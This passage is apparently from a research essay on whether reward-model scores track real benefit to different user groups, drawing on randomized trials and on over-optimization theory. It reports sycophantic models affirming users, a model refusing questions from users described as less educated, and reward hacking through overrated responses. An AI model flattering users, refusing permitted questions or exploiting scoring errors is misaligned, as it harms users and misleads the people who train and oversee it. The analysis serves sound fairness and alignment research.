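With a heavy penalty, neither group gains much, and with a light one, both get the better response almost every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a light penalty allows a small gap in scores to shift a lot of probability. That helps group B here, but it would also magnify the effect of any mistake in the scores.

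Some training algorithms correct for scale automatically. The original form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average score for a prompt from each response's score, then divides the result by the spread of scores for that prompt. This would remove much of group B's disadvantage, but it would also give a trivial difference between two responses as much influence as a serious one.

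A small lead is appropriate if the two responses are about equally good for group B, or if people in the group want different things. But comparisons determine only the product $k_g\,\Delta u$, so careless judges choosing between very different responses can produce the same data as careful judges choosing between similar ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes these cases by assuming one true reward and judges who differ in how reliably they choose the response with more of it. Under this assumption, if two groups judge the same pairs, the group whose choices are closer to chance has the noisier judges. But the assumption also rules out real differences in what groups want, which are often the reason for comparing them.

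Asking judges how much better a response is would provide more information. Lambert describes a loss that Meta used for Llama 2:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger when judges report a bigger difference. If they rate one response 5 and the other 2, $m$ could be 3, which pushes the reward model to score the first further above the second. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 because its improvements were diminishing. The margin also doesn't fix the level of the scores, since $c(x)$ still cancels.

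### Fixing the level with ratings

The loss has this invariance only when the reward model is trained on comparisons. Developers can instead collect an absolute judgement of each response, although Lambert says most developers train on rankings and keep any ratings as extra information.

The clearest case of comparable scores is an outcome reward model, which learns from answers individually labelled correct or incorrect. Its scores convert to probabilities, so a score of 2 means an 88% chance that the answer is correct. Adding 3 to that score would raise the probability to 99%, but if 12% of such answers are wrong, this would increase the loss. The training data therefore determine the level of the scores. If the average is 80% for one group's answers and 60% for another's, the gap is meaningful, and a developer can check it against the actual error rates. However, this works only for questions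 with checkable answers.

Ratings of helpfulness or quality are harder to compare. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, notes that on a scale from 0 to 100, some people use only a narrow range, some spread their ratings out, and some start from a higher baseline. A model trained on the pooled ratings fits an average rater who may not exist. If people in group A are generous raters, the answers they receive will get higher scores than equally good answers to group B.

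A developer could subtract each person's average rating from their ratings, but that might remove the inequality the audit is meant to detect. Group B's ratings may be low because its members are strict, or because the assistant serves them badly. Having both groups rate some of the same answers would help distinguish these explanations, provided the shared answers are equally useful to both groups.

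Combining ratings with comparisons doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) develops methods that use both, but its theory represents the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt.

Half of the invariance result, the part about the best policy, applies to any reward model, even one trained on perfect ratings. Ratings can make a gap in mean scores informative to an auditor, but if the gap is only a difference in level, closing it will not improve the assistant through reinforcement learning.

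### Comparing answers to different questions

Sun and colleagues propose asking judges to compare responses to different prompts, since the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require the prompts to match. These comparisons would fix the level of one group's scores relative to the other's. For example, the reward model predicts a 95% probability that a judge will prefer the group A response that scored 2 to the group B response that scored −1. Adding 3 to group B's scores lowers that probability to 50%. Real judgements would show which prediction is more accurate. With enough comparisons to connect all the prompts, the scores could still be shifted only by adding the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the gap between groups.

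The motive for comparing answers across prompts was accuracy, not fairness. Two answers to the same question are often similar, which makes it hard for a judge to pick the better one. Answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality, so judges should make fewer mistakes when comparing them. In experiments with six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at choosing among several responses. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when their quality varied widely.

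These results provide little evidence about whether groups' scores become comparable. The researchers simulated human judges with other reward models, which already gave every response a number. The test was also to pick the best response to a single prompt, which doesn't depend on the overall level of a group's scores.

A judge choosing between a good answer about a heating grant and a slightly better one about a film could reasonably ask whether "better" means better written or more important. If it means better written, the scores will be comparable, but not as measures of benefit. If it means more important, the judge has to decide how much a warm home is worth to one stranger compared with an enjoyable evening for another.

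### When the level does count

The level matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, as in the earlier example of filtering conversations by a minimum score. Lambert gives another example, in which a developer generates four responses to each of five prompts and fine-tunes the assistant on five of them. Choosing the five highest scores overall, rather than the best response to each prompt, selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. Adding 0.2 to all the scores for the fifth prompt would get one of its responses selected. If that prompt were the only one from group B, the group's presence in the training data would depend on the level of the prompt's scores, which the comparisons never determined.

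Abdel Magid and colleagues warn of a related problem with image generators, where using reward models to curate a dataset skews it demographically. In their case the images are the responses, so the bias can affect training as well as filtering.

When a reward model is used as a filter, a gap in mean scores between groups can be a useful warning. But equal means aren't quite the right goal, because one group's responses may actually be worse. A better audit would have people identify equally good responses from each group and check whether the same share passes the filter. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked how ill Black and White patients were at the threshold for extra care.

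The level of a group's scores also affects whether MaxMin-RLHF treats that group as worst off. Each group's reward model learns from comparisons and has its own arbitrary zero, so the method may select a group only because of where training happened to set the zeros.

### The old problem of comparing utilities

Economists argued about a similar problem in the 1930s. Lionel Robbins held that no observation could establish that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another. In 1938 he recalled a story about an official who explained utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he did not think evidence could settle the disagreement. He considered treating people as equally capable of satisfaction an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding.

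John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people compare utilities all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He also proved that, if individuals and society both satisfy certain conditions of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W=\sum_i a_i\,u_i$$

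Multiplying one person's utility by ten can change which option is best, but adding a constant to it cannot, because the constant changes $W$ by the same amount for every option. Level and scale play the same roles here as in a reward model, and the Brahmin's claim was about scale. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how one person's units compare with another's.

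Different rules for distributing benefit require different comparisons. Maximizing a sum requires comparable units, while maximin also requires comparable levels, because it depends on who is worst off. Equal benefit falls between the two. Benefit is a difference, so it has a natural zero that scores lack, but it still needs a common unit. Dollars or exam marks can provide one, although $100 is probably worth more to a poor user than to a rich one.

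Researchers who study reward models often take such comparisons for granted. *The Sign Estimator*, for instance, defines its target as the average of users' utilities. But an ordinary reward model does not learn that average. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, when judges disagree, the model ranks each response by how often a random person would prefer it to a random alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any score to any response. This ranking is the Borda count, a voting rule that does not account for how strongly people feel.

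Suppose 60 people would gain 1 unit of benefit from response P instead of Q, and 40 would gain 5 units from Q instead of P. P wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.4 points higher, although choosing Q would produce total gains of 200 units and choosing P only 60. Counting votes avoids the comparison that Robbins thought impossible, but in effect it treats everyone's preference as equally strong, which is also a judgement about how people compare.

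### What agreement rates can and cannot rescue

Agreement rates don't depend on the zero point, and they stay the same even if each group has a different scale, so they are a much sounder basis for comparing groups than mean scores.

But training depends on how far apart two responses score, as well as on which scores higher. In the earlier example, the reward model ranked the better response first in both groups, yet with $\beta=1$ the assistant gave it to 88% of users in one group and 62% in the other. Choi and colleagues' version of agreement, which averages the probability given to the preferred response, would detect this difference in scale.

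Noisy judges limit how high either version can go, as does disagreement within a group. If group A's judges choose the better response 88% of the time and group B's do so 62% of the time, a reward model that always ranks the responses correctly will agree with the judges 88% of the time for group A and 62% for group B. It can't do better for group B on those pairs, so the only way to close the gap is to rank group A's responses wrongly.

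Agreement rates also depend on which pairs are tested. Sun and colleagues calculate that a judge of fixed ability will label 67% of pairs correctly at one spread of response quality, and 78% when that spread doubles. A group whose test pairs contain responses closer in quality will therefore tend to have a lower agreement rate, even if its judges are just as careful and the reward model serves it just as well. Testing every group on the same pairs would avoid this, but would leave out the questions that only some groups ask.

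Finally, an agreement rate gives every pair the same weight. A reward model might agree with each group 75% of the time but make all its mistakes for group A on the wording of birthday messages and all its mistakes for group B on the dose of a medicine.

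## Whether equally good answers bring equal benefit

Equal scores, or equal agreement with each group's preferences, would make an assistant equally useful to each group only if users gained about the same from equally good answers. Researchers can test this with randomized trials, in which they give an assistant to some people and not to others, then compare its effects on different kinds of user.

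### Business advice in Kenya

The strongest evidence that similar answers can have very different results comes from a field experiment on small businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook adverts in 2023 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

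The researchers picked 322 owners at random and gave them a business adviser on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 owners got a standard business guide. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, and only one owner in the study mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business. The study therefore comes close to comparing the adviser with no help at all, which is the comparison needed to measure benefit.

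Owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before the adviser became available and four in the two months after. The researchers combined these figures into an index, measured in standard deviations. As planned in advance, they split the owners into weaker and stronger halves by earlier performance. The table gives the 2024 paper's estimates of the effects on the index, and the approximate changes in revenue and profit from the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

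| | Effect on the index | 95% confidence interval | Revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | no clear change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | nearly 10% lower |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | over 15% higher |

The loss is better established than the gain, because the interval for the stronger owners' gain includes zero. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses, the p-value was 0.02 for the weaker owners' loss and 0.09 for the stronger owners' gain. They found no clear difference between men and women, or between people who had used ChatGPT often and those who hadn't. An auditor who compared only men with women would probably have reported no problem.

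The two halves used the adviser in much the same way. Among weaker owners, 88% asked it at least one question, compared with 84% of stronger owners. Weaker owners received 22 suggestions on average and stronger owners 26. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the text of the conversations which half an owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time using the questions and 48% using the answers, no better than chance. This shows that the answers were similar, though not necessarily equally good, and the test was too small to rule out modest differences. Nobody scored the answers with a reward model, but answers this similar would probably have had close average scores.

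Weaker and stronger owners then made different changes to their businesses. In the surveys, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and having the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising lose money unless they bring in enough extra sales. Stronger owners with the adviser described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power for blackouts.

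It is less clear why they chose differently. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues gave another explanation, that weaker owners had asked for help with harder tasks. Both explanations come from exploratory analysis, since the researchers randomized who got the adviser but not which suggestions people carried out. Weaker owners may have had less cash to spend on new stock, or thinner margins, so that the same price cut hurt them more. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers attribute the difference to owners' judgement, which may well be right, but the data can't establish it.

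GPT-4 is also more than three years old. A current model might ask about the business first and offer fewer generic suggestions, but its greater fluency could also make a bad suggestion more persuasive. Only a new trial would show which effect is larger. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would help most people, and that human coaches might fill the gap in expertise.

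### Tasks in which weaker users gained more

In many workplace trials, weaker users gain the most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in late 2025. Each participant read background documents and an email from an imaginary boss, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

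The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14. The people who would otherwise have done worse therefore benefited more. A developer who insisted on equal benefit would have to treat this as a fault, but someone who gives priority to the worse-off would welcome it.

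Participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Less educated people who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so they had learned something from the task or at least remembered more of it. But they still scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than the more educated people who had used it. How much the assistant narrowed the gap therefore depends partly on whether we care about the work people produce with it or what they can do alone.

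One likely reason the results in Argentina and Kenya differ is that the assistant in Argentina could do much of the job itself. The documents contained everything it needed, and its output was close to the finished product. A Kenyan owner had to pick from a list of suggestions, find the money and time to carry one out, and wait for customers to respond. Otis and colleagues explain their result similarly.

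Earlier research mostly fits this explanation. Cruces and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. In another trial, with 758 management consultants, work quality rose by about 43% for weaker consultants and 17% for stronger ones.

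There are exceptions. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced ones, though three field experiments with developers found larger gains among the less experienced. In a university debating competition, more able students gained more. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT lowered people's scores on a mathematics task, especially for low-ability participants who struggled to spot its mistakes. An assistant that can do the whole job helps weaker users most when its work is right, but they are also the least able to fix its mistakes.

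People also differ in how much they use an assistant. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of customer-service agents had a usage rate of 39%, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reports the reverse for an AI tutor in schools, which weaker students used less than stronger ones. When schools added human tutors, the state-test scores of students one standard deviation below average rose by a further 0.15 standard deviations. Reward-model scores don't measure the benefit that students miss by never asking a question.

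### Learning with an assistant

In education, the finished homework matters less than what students remember afterwards. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python programming or game theory. Two thirds of them could use a GPT model while studying and doing an assignment. Everyone then took an exam without it.

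Students from higher-ranked universities, and those who already knew more, tended to gain more from the assistant. They were also more likely to try a problem before asking for help, or to check and correct the assistant's answers. Students who did this got better exam results, while those who just copied the answers did little better than students with no assistant.

These habits explain only part of the advantage, accounting for 14% to 19% of the link between students' backgrounds and their exam scores in game theory and about 31% in Python. The researchers also didn't assign the habits at random, so some of the apparent effect may come from motivation. Still, one student can learn how to solve a problem from a correct solution while another learns almost nothing from the same one.

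Other evidence from education is less discouraging. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor with English pupils taking science GCSEs, the exams at age 16. It found an effect of 0.28 standard deviations for pupils eligible for the Pupil Premium, extra school funding for disadvantaged children, and 0.35 for the rest. But the interval for the disadvantaged pupils ran from −0.04 to 0.59, so we can't tell from the trial whether they gained as much as the others, more, or nothing.

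The gap in benefit can also depend on when researchers measure it. In *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), stronger students improved early, while weaker ones improved later, after they had time to learn the basics. Researchers running a short trial of the same system could find a large inequality that would partly close later.

The table compares the trials in Argentina, England and Kenya, with effects in standard deviations.

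| Trial | What it measured | Weaker or disadvantaged users | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | A written reply | +1.24 | +0.83 |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | Science attainment | +0.28 | +0.35 |
| Otis and colleagues | Revenue and profit | −0.09 | +0.19 |

Across the three trials, the further the outcome was from the text the assistant wrote, the smaller the effect was and the worse weaker users did relative to stronger ones. Three trials can't establish a rule, especially since they used different models and defined their groups differently, and a standard deviation of profit doesn't represent the same benefit as one of exam marks. But the pattern is a reason to be cautious about using the quality of assisted work as a measure of benefit.

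### Personal advice

Many people also ask assistants about their health, careers and relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which a representative sample of 2,302 people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

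Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. They followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Yet their well-being was no better than the control group's, with a difference of −0.02 on the study's scale (interval −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, they had felt slightly worse.

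People who followed the advice did report a greater improvement in well-being than people who ignored it. The same was true of those who followed advice about hobbies, so perhaps people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better anyway. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how anyone would have felt without one. It measures the benefit of personal advice over a chat about hobbies, which may itself have done people some good.

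Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. Education and gender made no clear difference. These subgroup results cover who followed the advice, not who felt better for it, so they don't show that benefit was unequal. But if an assistant gave everyone the same bad advice, it would probably affect some groups more than others.

Users don't reliably notice when advice is bad. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, of sycophancy in 11 language models. When people asked about conflicts with others, the models took the user's side 49% more often than humans did. The researchers then had more than 2,400 people talk to either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. People rated the two kinds of model as equally objective, but those who talked to the sycophantic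 one trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize.

A reward model that learned from these users would give high scores to advice that may damage their relationships. The harm could easily be greater for lonely people, who may not have frank friends to tell them the other side of the story. This is a guess, because the published summary gives only overall results. A separate question is whether training would teach an assistant to flatter the users most open to flattery.

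An assistant that knows more about its users might serve them more equally, but in the British trial, participants whose model had their personal details ended up no better off than the control group. They did follow its advice slightly more often than participants whose model lacked such details (77.7% against 73.6%), and they reported slightly higher well-being at the end.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied personalization by having 992 people seek relationship advice from a model every day for five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had the results of a survey about the user, and a third had neither. People's sense of how competent and useful the model was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and what they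 were willing to share. The study measured attitudes and behaviour over a few days, so it doesn't show whether anyone's relationships improved. But its results suggest that new and regular users may rate equally good advice differently, which is a further problem with ratings.

### Whether some users get worse answers

These points would matter less if answer quality varied so much between groups that equalizing it was the obvious first step. In 2024, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found large differences. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model, and put a short description of the user before each question. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user was described as having little education or as a non-native English speaker.

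Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. In one refusal it mentioned "your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same kind of question for other people. The researchers suggest that human feedback may be partly to blame, because judges who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that their descriptions were caricatures, and few real users introduce themselves this way.

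In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested a subtler signal by taking real ChatGPT prompts and changing only the user's first name. They found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity between names associated with different genders or races. Across a random set of English prompts, fewer than 0.1% of response pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype, though the rate was higher for stories. These biases were 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning, so training on rewards doesn't always worsen bias the way it did for Demir and colleagues.

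The two studies are compatible. A name reveals much less about a person than a description does. Changing the name also leaves the rest of the prompt the same, so the test misses any difference that arises because groups write differently or ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues say they can't determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer tests have had mixed results. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took Chinese-language requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of fluency, from very poor to excellent. They collected responses from 34 open-weight models, and another language model graded the responses out of 5. The grader had an accurate translation of each request, so it could judge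 whether the response did what the user wanted.

The researchers rated each prompt from 1 to 4 on aspects of fluency such as vocabulary, spelling and development of ideas. An extra point on one aspect was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 in the grade. Going from worst to best on the most important aspect would therefore add about 0.4. By the study's estimates, a model has to be about a hundred times larger to gain as much. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they replied to badly organized prompts with less organized text. Someone who asks for help with a letter because their English is weak may therefore get a worse letter than a fluent writer would.

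Some of this gap may have little to do with English. A prompt rated low for its ideas is vague, and a human helper would struggle with it too. The grader's marks also correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

Users who write in their own language may also get worse answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers checked that their grader, another language model, was not simply biased against Hindi. Answers first written in English still scored higher after translation into Hindi than Hindi answers did after translation into English.

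Stronger models may have closed the gap on technical questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on engineering questions in Persian and English. It found no overall difference in accuracy between the languages, but changing the language turned up to a fifth of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Some of those changes may be chance, since each model answered only once, but individual users can get different answers even when average accuracy is equal. It is also unclear whether the gap has closed because the models are better or because engineering is easier to translate than advice.

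### The answer, the choice and the circumstances

The causes of unequal benefit can be separated with a simple model. Suppose a response $y$ contains several suggestions, and their effects add up. The average benefit to group $g$ is

$$B_g(y)=\sum_{a\in y} q_g(a\mid y)\,v_g(a)$$

Here $q_g(a\mid y)$ is the share of group $g$ who carry out suggestion $a$ after getting answer $y$, and $v_g(a)$ is how much better or worse off doing so leaves them. Two groups can benefit unequally because they get different answers ($y$), make different choices ($q_g$) or live in different circumstances ($v_g$).

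In this invented example, every shop owner gets the same answer, which suggests cutting prices and stocking a new product. The example compares group A with two versions of group B.

| | Cut prices | Stock the product | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% do it and lose $10 | 60% do it and gain $20 | $10 |
| Group B, with different choices | 60% do it and lose $10 | 20% do it and gain $20 | −$2 |
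| Group B, in different circumstances | 20% do it and lose $10 | 60% do it and gain $5 | $1 |

If the owners all ask the same question, a reward model gives the answer the same score, whichever row describes the people who receive it. The model has information about their choices or circumstances only if they write something relevant, such as that the shop has no savings.

A fair reward model could help most when the answers themselves differ in quality, because it scores the answers. If it ranks a clear reply above a muddled one for prompts in imperfect English, training should improve the replies to those prompts. But if it was trained on comparisons, the level of its scores is arbitrary. To find out whether one group's answers are worse overall, a developer would need to grade them in some other way, as Zhou and colleagues did.

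Calling the second cause "choice" doesn't make it the user's fault. Arneson and Cohen would not object to inequality for which people are truly responsible. The Kenyan owners who cut their prices chose to do so, but the adviser had suggested it, and many may have lacked the experience to see why it was wrong for their business.

A developer could still reduce the problem. If the assistant in the example stopped suggesting price cuts and nobody's other choices changed, group A's average benefit would rise from $10 to $12. Group B's would rise from −$2 to $4 if its members choose differently from group A's, and from $1 to $3 if their circumstances differ instead. Both groups gain, and the people who were worst at picking from the list gain the most. But a judge who expects readers to skip the bad suggestion has little reason to prefer the shorter answer, and may prefer the longer one for being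 more thorough. The reward model would need information about what people did with each answer, or at least a simulation of it, to learn that the shorter answer is better.

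## What optimization does to the gap between score and benefit

A reward model's scoring errors cause harm mainly when developers use the scores to train a model or select its answers. Both processes favour answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder a developer pushes for high scores, the more overrating affects which answers users get. If the reward model makes larger errors for one group, that group loses more of the benefit.

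### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Best-of-n selection, in which the reward model picks one of $n$ responses to a prompt, is the easiest case to work out. Let $V$ be the benefit of a response, measured from the average response to that prompt, so that 0 means average. Suppose that $V$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the score is the benefit plus an error:

$$S = V + e$$

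The error is also normal with a mean of 0 and independent of benefit. Suppose its variance, $v_g$, is 0.25 for group A and 1 for group B, perhaps because the judges knew less about group B's circumstances.

The score then has variance $1+v_g$, and the winning score averages

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}]=m_n\sqrt{1+v_g}$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.42 for 8 and 1.77 for 16. To get from score to benefit we need the average benefit of responses with a given score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which here reduces to

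$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{1+v_g}$$

Only part of a high score reflects benefit, and the larger the error variance, the smaller that part. Combining the two results gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}]=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+v_g}}$$

Error variance therefore raises the winning score and lowers the benefit.

| Responses generated | Score, A | Score, B | Benefit, A | Benefit, B | Benefit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
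| 4 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 2.62 | 3.31 | 2.10 | 1.66 | 0.44 |

Group B has higher scores but lower benefit in every row, so an auditor who compared mean scores would conclude that the assistant served group B better. A developer who wanted equal scores might then cut group B to 8 responses while group A kept 16. The scores would nearly match, at 2.01 and 1.97, but group B's benefit would fall from 1.25 to 1.01, and the benefit gap would widen from 0.33 to 0.57.

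A developer who knew the error variances could divide each group's scores by $1+v_g$. The average winning score in each group would then equal the group's average benefit, so an audit of scores would show the true gap. The gap would stay the same, because dividing all of a group's scores by the same number doesn't change which response wins. To raise group B's average benefit to 1.58, the developer would have to make the reward model more accurate for group B or generate about 50 responses for each of the group's prompts.

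Accuracy is a better guide to benefit than mean scores here. Of two random responses, the reward model ranks the more beneficial one first 85% of the time in group A and 75% of the time in group B. Making those rates equal would also make benefit equal, which supports the case for equal agreement rates. But auditors measure agreement with the judges, so they can't detect the judges' own errors.

### When people like what harms them

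The error need not be independent of benefit. Flattery, for example, can raise an answer's score and make it worse for the user at the same time. Let the error have standard deviation $k$ and correlation $\rho$ with benefit. The benefit of the winning response becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}]=m_n\,\frac{1+\rho k}{\sqrt{1+k^2+2\rho k}}$$

The sign depends on the numerator, which is negative when $\rho<-1/k$. Since a correlation can't go below −1, this requires $k>1$, so the error has to vary more than benefit does. When the numerator is negative, selecting by score does worse than choosing a response at random, and generating more responses makes the result worse still. The table shows group B with an error variance of 4 ($k=2$), where the numerator is negative for correlations below −0.5.

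| Correlation of error with benefit | Score, best of 16 | Benefit, best of 4 | Benefit, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| −0.4 | 3.26 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| −0.6 | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.22 |

In the bottom row, group B's winning response scores higher on average than group A's (1.97), but it is worse than an average response. Under the same reward model, group A's benefit is 1.58. More selection helps group A and hurts group B, so no single $n$ is best for both.

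A correlation of −0.6 means that most of what makes an answer popular also makes it bad. That seems implausible for ordinary questions, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet, but is easier to imagine when people want reassurance about a bad decision.

### Rare but enormous errors

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but more common in a *heavy-tailed* one. Losses from natural disasters are heavy-tailed, for example, and a single disaster can cause greater losses than all the others combined. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

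Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's error is independent of benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average benefit of responses scoring above a threshold falls back to that of an ordinary response as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every response above a high enough threshold gets there through error. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and there is no upper limit on how good a response can be, benefit keeps growing as the drift penalty is loosened.

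The penalty for moving away from the starting model offers less protection than we might expect. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying as close as we like to the starting model, by very occasionally producing a vastly overrated response. For example, a response overrated by 10,000 points that appears once in a thousand times adds 10 points to the average, even if the other 999 responses stay the same. The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

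A few large errors can create a difference between two groups. As a simplified example, suppose the reward model has an error variance of 0.25 for both groups, but 1% of the responses to group B also contain a phrase that adds 20 points to the score without affecting benefit.

| Responses generated | Benefit, A | Benefit, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
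| 100 | 2.24 | 0.98 | 1.27 |

With 4 responses the phrase seldom comes up. With 100, at least one response contains it 63% of the time, and that response wins whatever its quality. Group B's benefit rises and then falls, while group A's goes on rising. Yet in a test on random pairs, the phrase would lower the reward model's accuracy for group B by less than one percentage point. An audit of agreement rates would almost certainly miss it. (This error has a maximum size, so it isn't truly heavy-tailed. With thousands of responses, many would contain the phrase, and the reward model would start choosing well among those.)

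Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and they searched for strings with unusually high scores. One test on random strings was ambiguous, but the others suggested light tails. The best strings from the search were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of divergence while barely raising the score. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors, and the tests did not compare groups. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes testing, before release, whether a reward model's highest scores are calibrated against independent evidence of quality. To catch the phrase in the example, a developer would need to run such a test separately on group B.

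### How over-optimization looks in experiments

Over-optimization is pushing a policy so far towards high scores that true quality levels off or falls. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of it in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

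The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score fitted a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the responses have moved from the starting model's, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $b$ is how quickly over-optimization sets in. The curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$. Gao and colleagues fitted it to experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed its prediction with 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $b\log d$ in place of $b\,d$.

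Independent normal errors can't produce this fall, because with them benefit keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to give them higher scores, even when they are far too long.

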